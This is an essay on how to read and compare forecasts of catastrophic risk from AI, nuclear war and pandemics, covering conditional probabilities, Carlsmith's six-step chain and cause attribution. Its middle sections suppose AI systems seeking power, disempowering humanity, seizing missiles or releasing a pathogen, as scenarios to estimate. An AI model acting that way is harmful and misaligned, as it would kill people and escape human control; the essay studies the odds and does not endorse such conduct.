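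## Figures that assume something has already happened

Some published risk estimates apply only if something happens first, such as the arrival of AGI or the use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. People often quote these figures without the condition. Leaving it out usually makes the danger look larger, because forecasters mostly ask about conditions that raise the risk.

### The law of total probability

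The law of total probability turns a conditional probability into an unconditional one. If E is the catastrophe and A is the condition, then

P(E) = P(E given A) × P(A) + P(E given not A) × (1 − P(A))

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AGI arrives by 2070 and 0.5% if it doesn't, and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by then. Their overall estimate is 6.2% (60% of 10%, plus 40% of 0.5%). Reporting it as 10% would overstate it by more than half.

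The overall figure must lie between the two conditional ones. This gives a test of whether someone's forecasts are consistent, and many people fail it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of the US economy overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They invited people whose overall forecast fell outside the range of their conditional ones to reconsider, and dropped the forecasts that still fell outside it. For economic growth, that left 64 of 69 economists but only 261 of 401 members of the public.

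Dropping a condition does little harm if the forecaster is almost sure it will come true. In a recurring survey, AI researchers rate the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence on the assumption that it "will at some point exist". The title of a question on the betting site Manifold, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, omits that assumption. A researcher who answers 5% and is 95% sure that such machines will exist someday has an overall risk estimate of at least 4.75%, so the omission makes very little difference. A condition with a deadline, such as "AGI by 2070", is much less certain, so dropping it matters more.

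### Extinction risk if AGI arrives by 2070

After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world just as profoundly. It also asked about "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. Hadshar lists the answers alongside the tournament forecasts of the same 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts.

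| Median forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' risk estimate more than quadruples when they assume AGI will arrive, and the experts' triples. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from about nine to six, so the two groups disagree mostly about what AGI would do and only partly about whether it will come in time.

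These medians are hard to reconcile. The unconditional risk can't be lower than the conditional risk times the chance of the condition. A person who held both of the superforecasters' median estimates could therefore give AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5%, and the limit for the experts' estimates is 33%. Yet in the tournament both groups thought an advanced AI system more likely than not before 2070, with a median date of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. The follow-up's definition of AGI may have been harder to meet than the tournament's list of capabilities. Also, the medians of separate questions needn't be consistent with each other.

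The wording may also have changed. In the tournament, participants gave the chance that AI causes extinction. The follow-up question was about "the probability of human extinction", without specifying AI as the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%, so someone who read the new question literally could have answered 1% while believing that AGI makes no difference. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, since they had just been asked to imagine AGI, but the fourfold rise is still weaker evidence than it looks.

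One advantage of a conditional forecast is that a reader can update the chance of the condition when the news changes. The forecasts of the institute's 2026 panel imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. Multiplying that by the experts' 6% gives an extinction risk of at least 3.6% by 2100, nearly double their 2%. The superforecasters' 1% becomes at least 0.6%. These results are rough because the panel defined AGI differently.

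### Slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave of the institute's LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, made the risk depend on how fast AI improves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years:

| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
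|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2050 and by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one, and the risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high. The risk also comes earlier in the rapid scenario, where the implied hazard rate is 0.2% a year before 2031, stays there until 2050 and then halves. In the slow scenario, the rate starts at about 0.02% a year and peaks between 2031 and 2050.

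A journalist could report that experts see a 10% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity this century. To work out their overall estimate, we need a probability for each scenario, including the moderate one. Karger and Kuusela's survey used the same three scenarios, and its economists put their probabilities at 38.6% (slow), 47.4% (moderate) and 14% (rapid). We also need a risk for the moderate scenario. One reasonable guess is the geometric mean of the risks in the other two, which is 0.28%, 2.2% and 4.5% for the three dates. The rows below use that guess, and all the weights except the economists' are invented.

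| Slow / moderate / rapid | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.23% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 39 / 47 / 14 (economists) | 0.30% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| 10 / 40 / 50 | 0.62% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| 0 / 10 / 90 | 0.93% | 4.7% | 9.4% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) provides a check by citing the same wave's expert forecasts that assume no scenario, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The economists' weights give figures very close to both. Some of that agreement is luck, because the result depends heavily on the guess about the moderate scenario. The economists' weights would give 3.1% by 2100 if moderate progress were as safe as slow progress, and 6.9% if it were as dangerous as rapid progress.

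It would be more natural to use LEAP's own weights, but the first ones it published were not probabilities. The original report gave a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. That percentage can differ a lot from the scenario's probability. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, would forecast a vote share of 24%. A forecaster who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 10% of the panel to choose "rapid". The team corrected its wording, and Karger and colleagues asked instead for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Treating the old vote shares as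 probabilities raises the 2050 figure only from 2.1% to 2.5%, so the mistake matters more for what people believe about AI progress than for the risk estimate.

The table also doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Forecasters argued that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but a future with rapid progress may also be one in which governments chose not to intervene, and that could account for some of the extra risk.

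### Which scenario 2026 resembles

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A capability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than the professional's salary for the same amount of time.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, few novel solutions | Rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in days to months |
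| Freelance software jobs | Half of those taking a day | Nearly all of those taking up to five days | No human does better |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home at human speed; taxis drive anywhere a person can | Do household chores in any home in the world, faster than people |

In mathematics, AI has already far exceeded the slow scenario. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported that some 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A strict judge could object that running so many agents surely cost more than paying one mathematician for 88 hours. The rapid scenario also requires new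 materials and cancer cures, which, unlike mathematics, can be slowed by laboratory work.

The evidence on paid work is less clear. Anthropic announced in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. At that score, human freelancers can still compete, though the index isn't limited to software. On software tasks alone, progress has been faster than LEAP's panel expected. In spring 2026 its median expert expected the best AI to complete tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

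Robots are behind even the moderate scenario, which requires driverless taxis that can go anywhere a human driver can. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure.

A panel choosing today could fairly settle on "moderate", since progress looks rapid in mathematics and slow in robotics. But four years remain, and events in 2026 give good reason to put the probability of rapid progress above the economists' 14%. Moving to the table's 10/40/50 row raises the risk by 2050 from 2.1% to 3.5%. This adjustment doesn't simply count the evidence used by LEAP's experts twice, because they answered in May and June, before the Navier–Stokes result.

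The compromise label may not suit a risk estimate very well. An AI that can design a pathogen or break into a power grid is dangerous even if it can't wash dishes, so the research row matters most for those dangers. But an AI that can't maintain its own power stations still needs people alive. Someone worried about engineered pandemics could therefore use the rapid figures already, while someone worried about AI replacing humanity should wait until robots can do such physical work.

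Bouchard (2025) makes a different complaint about the scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. Even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and the lack of a slower option could have raised people's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so a world with hardly any progress would count as slow, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Events have since weakened the complaint for research and software, but it still has some force for household robots.

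At least one row of LEAP's forecasts will be untestable whatever happens by 2030, because its condition won't have come true. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among those where nobody yet knows how far that success carries over.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Some estimates are built from a chain of conditional probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the danger into six steps, all by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened. The steps concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

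| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far | Chance of catastrophe from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
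| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The last two columns come from multiplying Carlsmith's numbers. Every figure in the table correctly reflects his 2021 view, but only the 5.1% is his estimate of existential catastrophe. The statement "a 40% chance that AI disempowers humanity" omits the condition that the first four steps have already happened. The overall chance of disempowerment is 5.4%. Someone who says 8% and someone who says 5% may agree, if the first assumes that the systems get built.

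The fourth row shows how easily an intermediate step in an argument can be listed with estimates of a different outcome. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 14% alongside forecasts that AI kills a tenth of humanity. A footnote explains where the figure comes from, but it is for an event that causes $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Such an event could kill far fewer than 800 million people.

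Multiplying the probabilities in a chain counts only the cases where every step happens and assigns zero probability to every other route to the catastrophe. If people build such systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, the second step fails but the catastrophe could still happen. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound, even for the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. He leaves out other dangers, such as people misusing AI that does what they ask.

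Critics also think long chains push estimates down because people rarely give any step more than about 90%. Ten steps at 90% multiply to only 35%, so an author can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. Carlsmith's fifth step assumes that AI has already done $1 trillion of damage and the world has failed to prevent it, which ought to change one's view of how well the world will cope next. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this proves little, because he was already used to his own answer. He also points out that a single overall forecast can hide how many things have to happen.

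In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Because the total is a product, modest increases in the first five steps, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double it. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### A nuclear chain from 2022

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) built a similar chain in October 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The group wanted to know whether it was safe to stay in London.

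| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year | 16% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine within a year of that | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London within a year of that | 23% | 0.36% |

The 16% is the figure most likely to make the news, and it is about 44 times the risk to London. The 23% is an even worse summary, because it assumes a nuclear conflict that the group thought had a 1.6% chance. The 0.36% for London isn't a yearly risk, because each step has its own year and the chain can take up to three. It also doesn't measure the risk of extinction or even of a general nuclear war, though one forecaster thought London would probably be a target only in a full-scale one.

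Samotsvety also checked the method against a direct estimate. A second version, with a month for each step, gave probabilities of 5.3%, 2.5% and 14%, which multiply to 0.019%. The forecasters' direct estimate of the chance of a strike on London in October was 0.066%, more than three times as high. The product should have been higher, because it allows up to three months rather than one. The direct estimate does include wars that start elsewhere, but the group judged that risk to be very low. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the results, trusted the product more and thought a threefold gap fairly normal for events this unlikely. Another forecaster distrusted the probabilities for the later steps because there is no modern experience of what happens after somebody uses a nuclear weapon.

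Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, so the 9.6% and the 23% were never tested. Anyone can still reuse them in a future crisis with a new probability for the first step, provided the later steps would be about as likely as they seemed in 2022.

### What people do about the danger

Every estimate of a future risk also assumes something about how hard people will try to prevent it. Ord's figures in *The Precipice* allow for humanity's likely response. He writes that they would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects us to remove before pulling the trigger.

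Taken literally, that image puts the century's total risk at one in three under business as usual, against his published one in six. The law of total probability then gives the risk if humanity does respond. If a serious response has a 75% chance, which is an invented figure, the risk with such a response has to be one in nine:

0.75 × 1/9 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 1/6

Ord doesn't say how much of the reduction he expects to come from AI risk, so readers can't convert his one in ten into a business-as-usual figure in this way. If AI risk also halved, the business-as-usual figure would be one in five.

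Other estimates assume a fixed level of effort to reduce the risk. Beard and colleagues read most of the estimates in their review that way, and the 2026 Delphi study reported separate results for business as usual and for added safeguards. Comparing such an estimate with one of Ord's makes its danger look worse than it would under his assumptions. The Delphi results can't simply be averaged to get a figure comparable to his, because the study didn't collect estimates of how likely the safeguards are.

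A figure that allows for the response, as Ord's does, is better for someone who wants to know what will probably happen. Someone deciding whether to fund the response needs both conditional figures, because the benefit is the difference between them. A low overall estimate can mislead a funder if it is low only because the forecaster expects governments to spend heavily on prevention. A government that cancelled the spending because of the estimate would raise the risk to the higher figure.

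## When one catastrophe has several causes

Suppose an AI system designs a virus, terrorists release it, and a billion people die. A table of risks might include those deaths under AI, under pandemics, under both or under neither, depending on how its author defines a cause. Adding the estimates for separate dangers can therefore count some catastrophes twice and miss others. The sum can be wrong even without overlap, because an early catastrophe can prevent a later one.

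### Attribution rules

The 2022 tournament's question on nuclear catastrophe counted deaths from a nuclear winter as well as deaths from the explosions. It also had a "but-for" test, under which an event counted only if it would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before it. One way to apply the test is to imagine that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the catastrophe would have been about as likely anyway, nuclear weapons didn't cause it under the test.

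Under this test, the reason for the launch doesn't matter. The Forecasting Research Institute distinguishes the accidental detonation of a weapon, which the tournament left out, from a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm. So if an AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening and a president launches nuclear weapons in response, the deaths count as nuclear deaths.

The deaths could count as AI deaths too. The tournament asked for the chance that AI "will cause" extinction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same institute, asked about extinction with AI as "a proximate cause", which allows for a second cause. In the false alarm case, both AI and nuclear weapons pass a but-for test, since the war would not have happened if either had been absent.

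The tournament's forecasters had such events in mind when they estimated AI risk. Hadshar quotes a team that imagined a military computer virus trained to start nuclear wars, which passes its test and then decides to start one for real. Many forecasters also mentioned an AI developing or releasing a deadly pathogen. Anyone who also included these events in their nuclear and pathogen forecasts counted them twice.

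Here is how a but-for test might treat four invented events that each kill a billion people:

| Event | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seizes control of missiles and fires them | Yes | Yes | No |
| A president launches after an AI's false alarm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Terrorists release a virus that an AI designed | Only if they needed the AI | No | Yes |
| Rivalry over AI leads to a conventional war and famine | Doubtful | No | No |

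The last event might appear under no heading at all, though it would still belong in a total for all causes.

Something similar may have happened with the tournament's questions on biological risk. Biosecurity experts put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1% and superforecasters put it at 0.01%, yet the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and bioweapon attacks. Williams suggests in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the experts may have been thinking of routes the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. The bioweapon questions covered attacks by states and by "non-state actors", meaning individuals, groups and organizations, so they may not have covered an AI acting alone.

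The 2026 LEAP survey also leaves it unclear whether the terrorists' virus would count. The Forecasting Research Institute's question calls the catastrophe both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related". The virus is clearly related to AI, but a strict reader could say that the terrorists caused the deaths. Answers to another question suggest that some panellists would blame AI. When the institute asked about a smaller "AI-driven" disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, panellists included people deliberately using AI as a weapon among the ways it could happen.

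A but-for test can also be too broad. If AI counts as the cause whenever different decisions about AI would have prevented a disaster, then a nuclear war in 2050 could count as an AI catastrophe because nobody had built a well-controlled AGI in time to stop it.

The choice of rule affects both totals and rankings. For two dangers,

P(AI or nuclear) = P(AI) + P(nuclear) − P(both)

The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons. The chance of at least one is about 6.1% if no catastrophe counts as both, but only 4% if every AI catastrophe is also a nuclear one. Suppose wars started by AI account for one of the four nuclear percentage points, and forecasters counted these wars only as nuclear. Moving that point to AI gives 3.13% for AI and 3% for nuclear weapons, which reverses the ranking without changing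 anyone's view of what will happen.

### Competing risks

Statisticians call dangers competing risks when the first to strike prevents the others. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity can die out only once. Let a be the hazard rate for extinction by AI and b the hazard rate for extinction by something else, and assume that both are constant and that neither danger affects the other. If nothing else could strike, the chance that AI causes extinction within T years would be

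1 − exp(−aT)

With the other danger present, AI has to strike first, and the chance of that is

a/(a + b) × [1 − exp(−(a + b)T)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that humanity dies out from either cause. The fraction in front is AI's share of the combined hazard rate, and so its share of the extinctions. Here are some invented risks over a century:

| AI, if nothing else could strike | Other danger, if AI couldn't strike | AI strikes first | Other danger strikes first | Either |
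|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1.96% | 3.96% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 19% |
| 10% | 63% | 6.4% | 60.5% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

When both risks are small, the correction to each is about half their product. In the first row that is 0.04 percentage points, which is too small to notice in estimates of these risks. In the third row the other risk is 1% a year, and the other catastrophe happens first in more than a third of the futures in which AI would otherwise have caused extinction.

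The benefit of removing AI risk is smaller still. In the third row, making AI completely safe would lower the total from 66.9% to 63.2%, a drop of 3.7 points, because the other danger would later destroy many of the worlds saved from AI. So 10%, 6.4% and 3.7% all describe the same AI risk. A forecaster asked whether AI "will cause" extinction should answer 6.4%, but one who thinks about AI in isolation will probably answer 10%.

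The correction also depends on when the danger comes. Suppose AI poses a single 10% chance of extinction when the transition happens, and the other danger still poses a 1% chance each year. If the transition comes at the end of 2030, AI's chance of causing extinction is 9.6%, because the other danger has had only four years to cause extinction first. If the transition comes at the end of 2090, the chance is 5.3%.

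The formulas suit extinction better than disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people who could still build dangerous AI, although the destruction of chip factories might delay them. Both catastrophes could then happen in the same century. The assumption that the dangers don't affect each other is also doubtful. One tournament team thought AI might make a nuclear first strike more feasible, make it less feasible or have no effect on its feasibility.

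### Testing sums against totals

The superforecasters' medians for 2100 offer a test, because the forecasters answered a separate question about total risk, so the total wasn't calculated from their estimates for each cause.

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
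| Other natural dangers | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Sum** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
| **Stated total** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

Overlapping causes and competing risks should both make the total risk smaller than the sum of the separate risks. Ord's figures fit that pattern, since his separate risks add up to 19% and his total is one in six, or about 17%. But the superforecasters' total is slightly larger than the sum for catastrophe and twice the sum for extinction.

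One possible reason is that the total includes dangers missing from the list, such as climate change, conventional war and technologies not yet invented. These could easily account for the extra percentage point of catastrophe risk. They are a weaker explanation for extinction, because their combined risk would have to be 0.53%, well above the 0.38% for AI. In Ord's estimates, by contrast, the dangers outside the tournament's list come to only a little over half the risk from AI.

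The forecasts for 2050 weaken this explanation further. The superforecasters put total extinction risk by then at 0.3%, while AI, nuclear weapons and natural dangers other than disease add up to 0.04%. There is no 2050 figure for pathogens, but adding their risk through 2100 brings the sum only to 0.05%. The listed causes account for less than a fifth of the total by 2050 and nearly half by 2100. If future inventions filled the gap, we'd expect the listed causes to account for a larger share of the risk by 2050 than by 2100.

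The gap could also come from using medians, even if every forecaster was perfectly consistent. Imagine three people who each worry about a different danger:

| | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Forecaster B | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Forecaster C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The medians for the three dangers add up to 0.3%, less than a tenth of the median total. This effect is strongest when people disagree widely, and Grilo's analysis found very wide disagreement about extinction from AI. It is probably the best explanation for the extinction gap, though confirming it would require each forecaster's answers.

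Some of the answers were also inconsistent. In the comments on Hadshar's article, a reader collected complaints from participants. One recalled forecasters who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans will ever live. A few careless answers wouldn't move a median much, but a more common habit might. For example, some forecasters may write 1% for any total that seems small but not negligible, and the superforecasters' median for total extinction risk is exactly 1%.

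The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, but that can't explain much of the extinction gap. Williams reports that the superforecasters' estimates of extinction from pathogens had been about ten times as high before the tournament. Multiplying the pathogen figures by ten would raise the sum only from 0.47% to about 0.58%.

The experts' forecasts don't show the same pattern. Adding up specialists' estimates for the dangers they study, leaving out natural dangers other than disease, gives about 24% for catastrophe and 4.6% for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median domain expert's totals as 20% and 6%, so the sum is higher than the total for catastrophe but lower for extinction. No single expert held all of the views in these sums, and the catastrophe sum may be too high because specialists tend to worry most about their own subject.

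These discrepancies make it hard to say how much of the total risk comes from AI. AI's share of catastrophic risk is similar either way, at 24% of the superforecasters' stated total and 27% of the sum. For extinction, AI accounts for 38% of the stated total but 81% of the sum, so a writer could cite the same survey to claim that AI makes up a minority of extinction risk or most of it.

### AI's share in the LEAP survey

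The ninth wave of LEAP avoided this problem by dividing each respondent's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of the risk from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert attributed about 67% of this century's catastrophe risk to AI if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

In the rapid scenario, the experts' medians for 2100 were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the slow scenario, the median for AI was 2%. If that were 30% of the total risk, the total would be nearly 7%, again leaving about 5%. These rough calculations from medians suggest that the experts expected rapid progress to add a large AI risk without changing other risks much. Some may have thought that AI would prevent other disasters, and some that it would make them more likely.

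One of two other estimates of AI's share falls within that range, and the other falls just below it. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* presents a model in which AI-related causes make up nearly half of the probability of global catastrophe, and nuclear war and biological risks make up most of the rest. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 433 forecasters gave a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". This figure appears alongside *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024). "Failure-mode" is narrower than "AI-related", because an AI that helped terrorists exactly as they asked would arguably not have failed.

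LEAP's panellists disagreed about whether AI's share can be separated from that of other causes. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Panellists who gave it a low share rejected this and treated the other main dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

The first group is probably right that AI will be present in most future disasters. Armies will use it to plan wars, and hospitals will use it during pandemics. But electricity is already present in nearly every disaster, and we don't classify those disasters as electrical. Under a but-for test, AI causes a war only if the war would have been very unlikely without it. It is still easy to imagine a supervolcano or a natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity without AI playing any part in how it began. Wars between nuclear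 powers are harder to classify, because historians might argue for decades about whether an AI system's advice was decisive.

Anyone using the 67% to decide how much to spend on AI safety needs an answer to that question. Suppose 3 of the 10 percentage points for AI in the rapid scenario come from wars and pandemics that involve AI but would have happened without it. Removing AI's contribution would then lower the total risk from 15% to 8%, while subtracting all 10 points would give 5%.

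## Putting AI, nuclear and pandemic figures on the same basis

Two risk estimates are comparable when they use the same outcome, rule for assigning causes, period and set of conditions. Published figures rarely match on all four, so they need to be converted before they are compared. Conversion can first remove a 70-fold gap between the estimates for AI and nuclear war, then restore most of it for a different reason.

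### The procedure

1. Choose the outcome. If possible, use one that at least one of the figures already has, because changing an outcome requires evidence about how often smaller disasters become larger ones.
2. Choose a rule for causes. Decide whether a nuclear war that an AI system starts counts under AI, nuclear weapons or both, and apply that to every figure.
3. Choose the period, with a start date and an end date.
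4. Choose the conditions. If one figure assumes that AGI arrives, either remove the assumption with the law of total probability or make the same assumption for the other figure.
5. Convert each figure and write down every assumption.
6. Wherever a conversion needs an assumption, try a low value and a high one, and carry both through to the result.

It is best to make the first four choices before doing any arithmetic, because someone who calculates first can easily settle on whichever period or outcome gives the answer they expected.

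If the nuclear figure is yearly and the AI figure runs to 2100, extending the nuclear figure to 2100 is safer than converting the AI figure to a yearly one, because a constant yearly rate suits nuclear war fairly well and AI badly. The median AI safety leader in the February 2026 survey gave a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. At a constant rate, that is 0.39% a year, and probably few of the respondents would accept that number for both 2027 and 2090.

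Aird (2020) compiled a spreadsheet that includes an early attempt at conversion. It converts estimates of the total risk from all causes into yearly and per-century probabilities, assuming the risk is constant over time. For example, the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance of extinction over five centuries becomes 6.9% per century. Three entries return errors because the spreadsheet has no number of years for them. The other eight range from 1.25% to 51% per century, with a median of 17.6%.

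That median combines estimates of different outcomes, though. Leslie estimated extinction, Ord estimated existential catastrophe, and the highest figure comes from Martin Rees, who gave even odds that our present civilization would survive the century. The spreadsheet also leaves its figures for single dangers unconverted, so it doesn't help readers compare AI with nuclear war.

### A worked example: 25% for AI and 0.35% for nuclear war

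In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, 13 of the best forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia before the end of that year (Metaculus, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2022). The safety leaders' 25% estimate for AI is 71 times as high.

The two figures measure different outcomes over different periods. Metaculus counted a war as full-scale if the two countries launched at least 100 warheads each, a threshold it admits is arbitrary, and it set no minimum number of deaths. A war between India and Pakistan would not count. The safety leaders' question covered outcomes in which everyone survives but loses control, and it named no cause, although most respondents presumably had AI in mind. The nuclear forecast covered about nine months, compared with 74 years for the AI figure. Neither figure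 has a stated condition, but the nuclear forecasters answered during a crisis.

Start with the period. If the risk of such a war is 0.35% in every year, the chance of one by 2100 is

1 − (1 − 0.0035)^74 = 23%

On the same basis, the AI figure is 1.1 times the nuclear one. Almost all of the original gap came from comparing a one-year estimate with a 75-year estimate.

Treating the 0.35% as a full year's risk understates the annual risk, because the forecast dates from 24 March, when only 282 days of 2022 remained. At the same rate, the risk over a full year is 0.45%, or 28.5% by 2100, which is slightly above the AI figure.

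Next comes the outcome. Humanity could survive a full-scale nuclear war. Among the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (XPT), the extinction share for nuclear catastrophes was 1.85%. Multiplying 23% by that share gives a 0.42% chance of extinction, and the AI figure is 59 times as high. (Applying the share to the yearly rate before compounding gives 0.48%, because that method allows for more than one war.)

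The AI figure still includes disempowerment, so the comparison isn't yet fair. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction. If that share applies to the safety leaders' 25%, their implied extinction figure is about 6.3%.

| Step | AI | Nuclear war | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 25% | 0.35% | 71 |
| Nuclear figure extended to 2100 | 25% | 23% | 1.1 |
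| Nuclear figure reduced to extinction | 25% | 0.42% | 59 |
| AI figure reduced to extinction too | 6.3% | 0.42% | 15 |

The figures 71 and 59 are close only by coincidence. The first comes from comparing nine months with 74 years, and the second from comparing extinction with a category that includes survivable outcomes.

Another way to match the outcomes is to keep disempowerment in the AI figure and add unrecoverable collapse to the nuclear one. If survivors fail to rebuild after 1% of the wars, the nuclear figure rises to 0.65% and the ratio is 38.

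### How wide the range is

Several of those steps, starting with the yearly rate, used a single value where nobody knows the right one. 2022 was a crisis year, so extending its rate to 2100 may exaggerate the danger. The Metaculus forecasters thought the risk was close to the Cold War average, which others had put at around 0.4% a year, so the projection assumes 74 more years at about that level. On the other hand, Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that the risk of nuclear war had increased since his 2020 book because of the invasion and a possible new arms race. An invented low rate of 0.1% a year gives 7% by 2100.

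The extinction share is also doubtful here, because it applies to catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. A war in which each side fired 100 warheads, mostly at missile silos and air bases, might kill far fewer. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and nuclear experts put it at 8%. If the 23% for full-scale war is right, no more than roughly 18% to 35% of such wars would kill a tenth of humanity. A quarter is a reasonable middle value, and would lower the extinction risk from 0.42% to 0.11%, close to the superforecasters' own estimate of 0.074%.

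Nuclear experts, however, had a higher extinction share than superforecasters, at 6.9%. Combining all the assumptions that lower the nuclear figure, and then all those that raise it, gives these limits:

| | Lowest | As worked above | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale war | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 7% | 23% | 28.5% |
| Fraction of wars that kill over 10% of humanity | 25% | 100% | 100% |
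| Extinction share of those wars | 1.85% | 1.85% | 6.9% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.42% | 2.0% |

If the AI extinction figure could be anywhere from 6.3% to the full 25%, AI is between about 3 and 760 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. This range is wider than anyone's real uncertainty because each end takes every assumption in the same direction, but even a much narrower range wouldn't support a headline that AI is "60 times" as dangerous.

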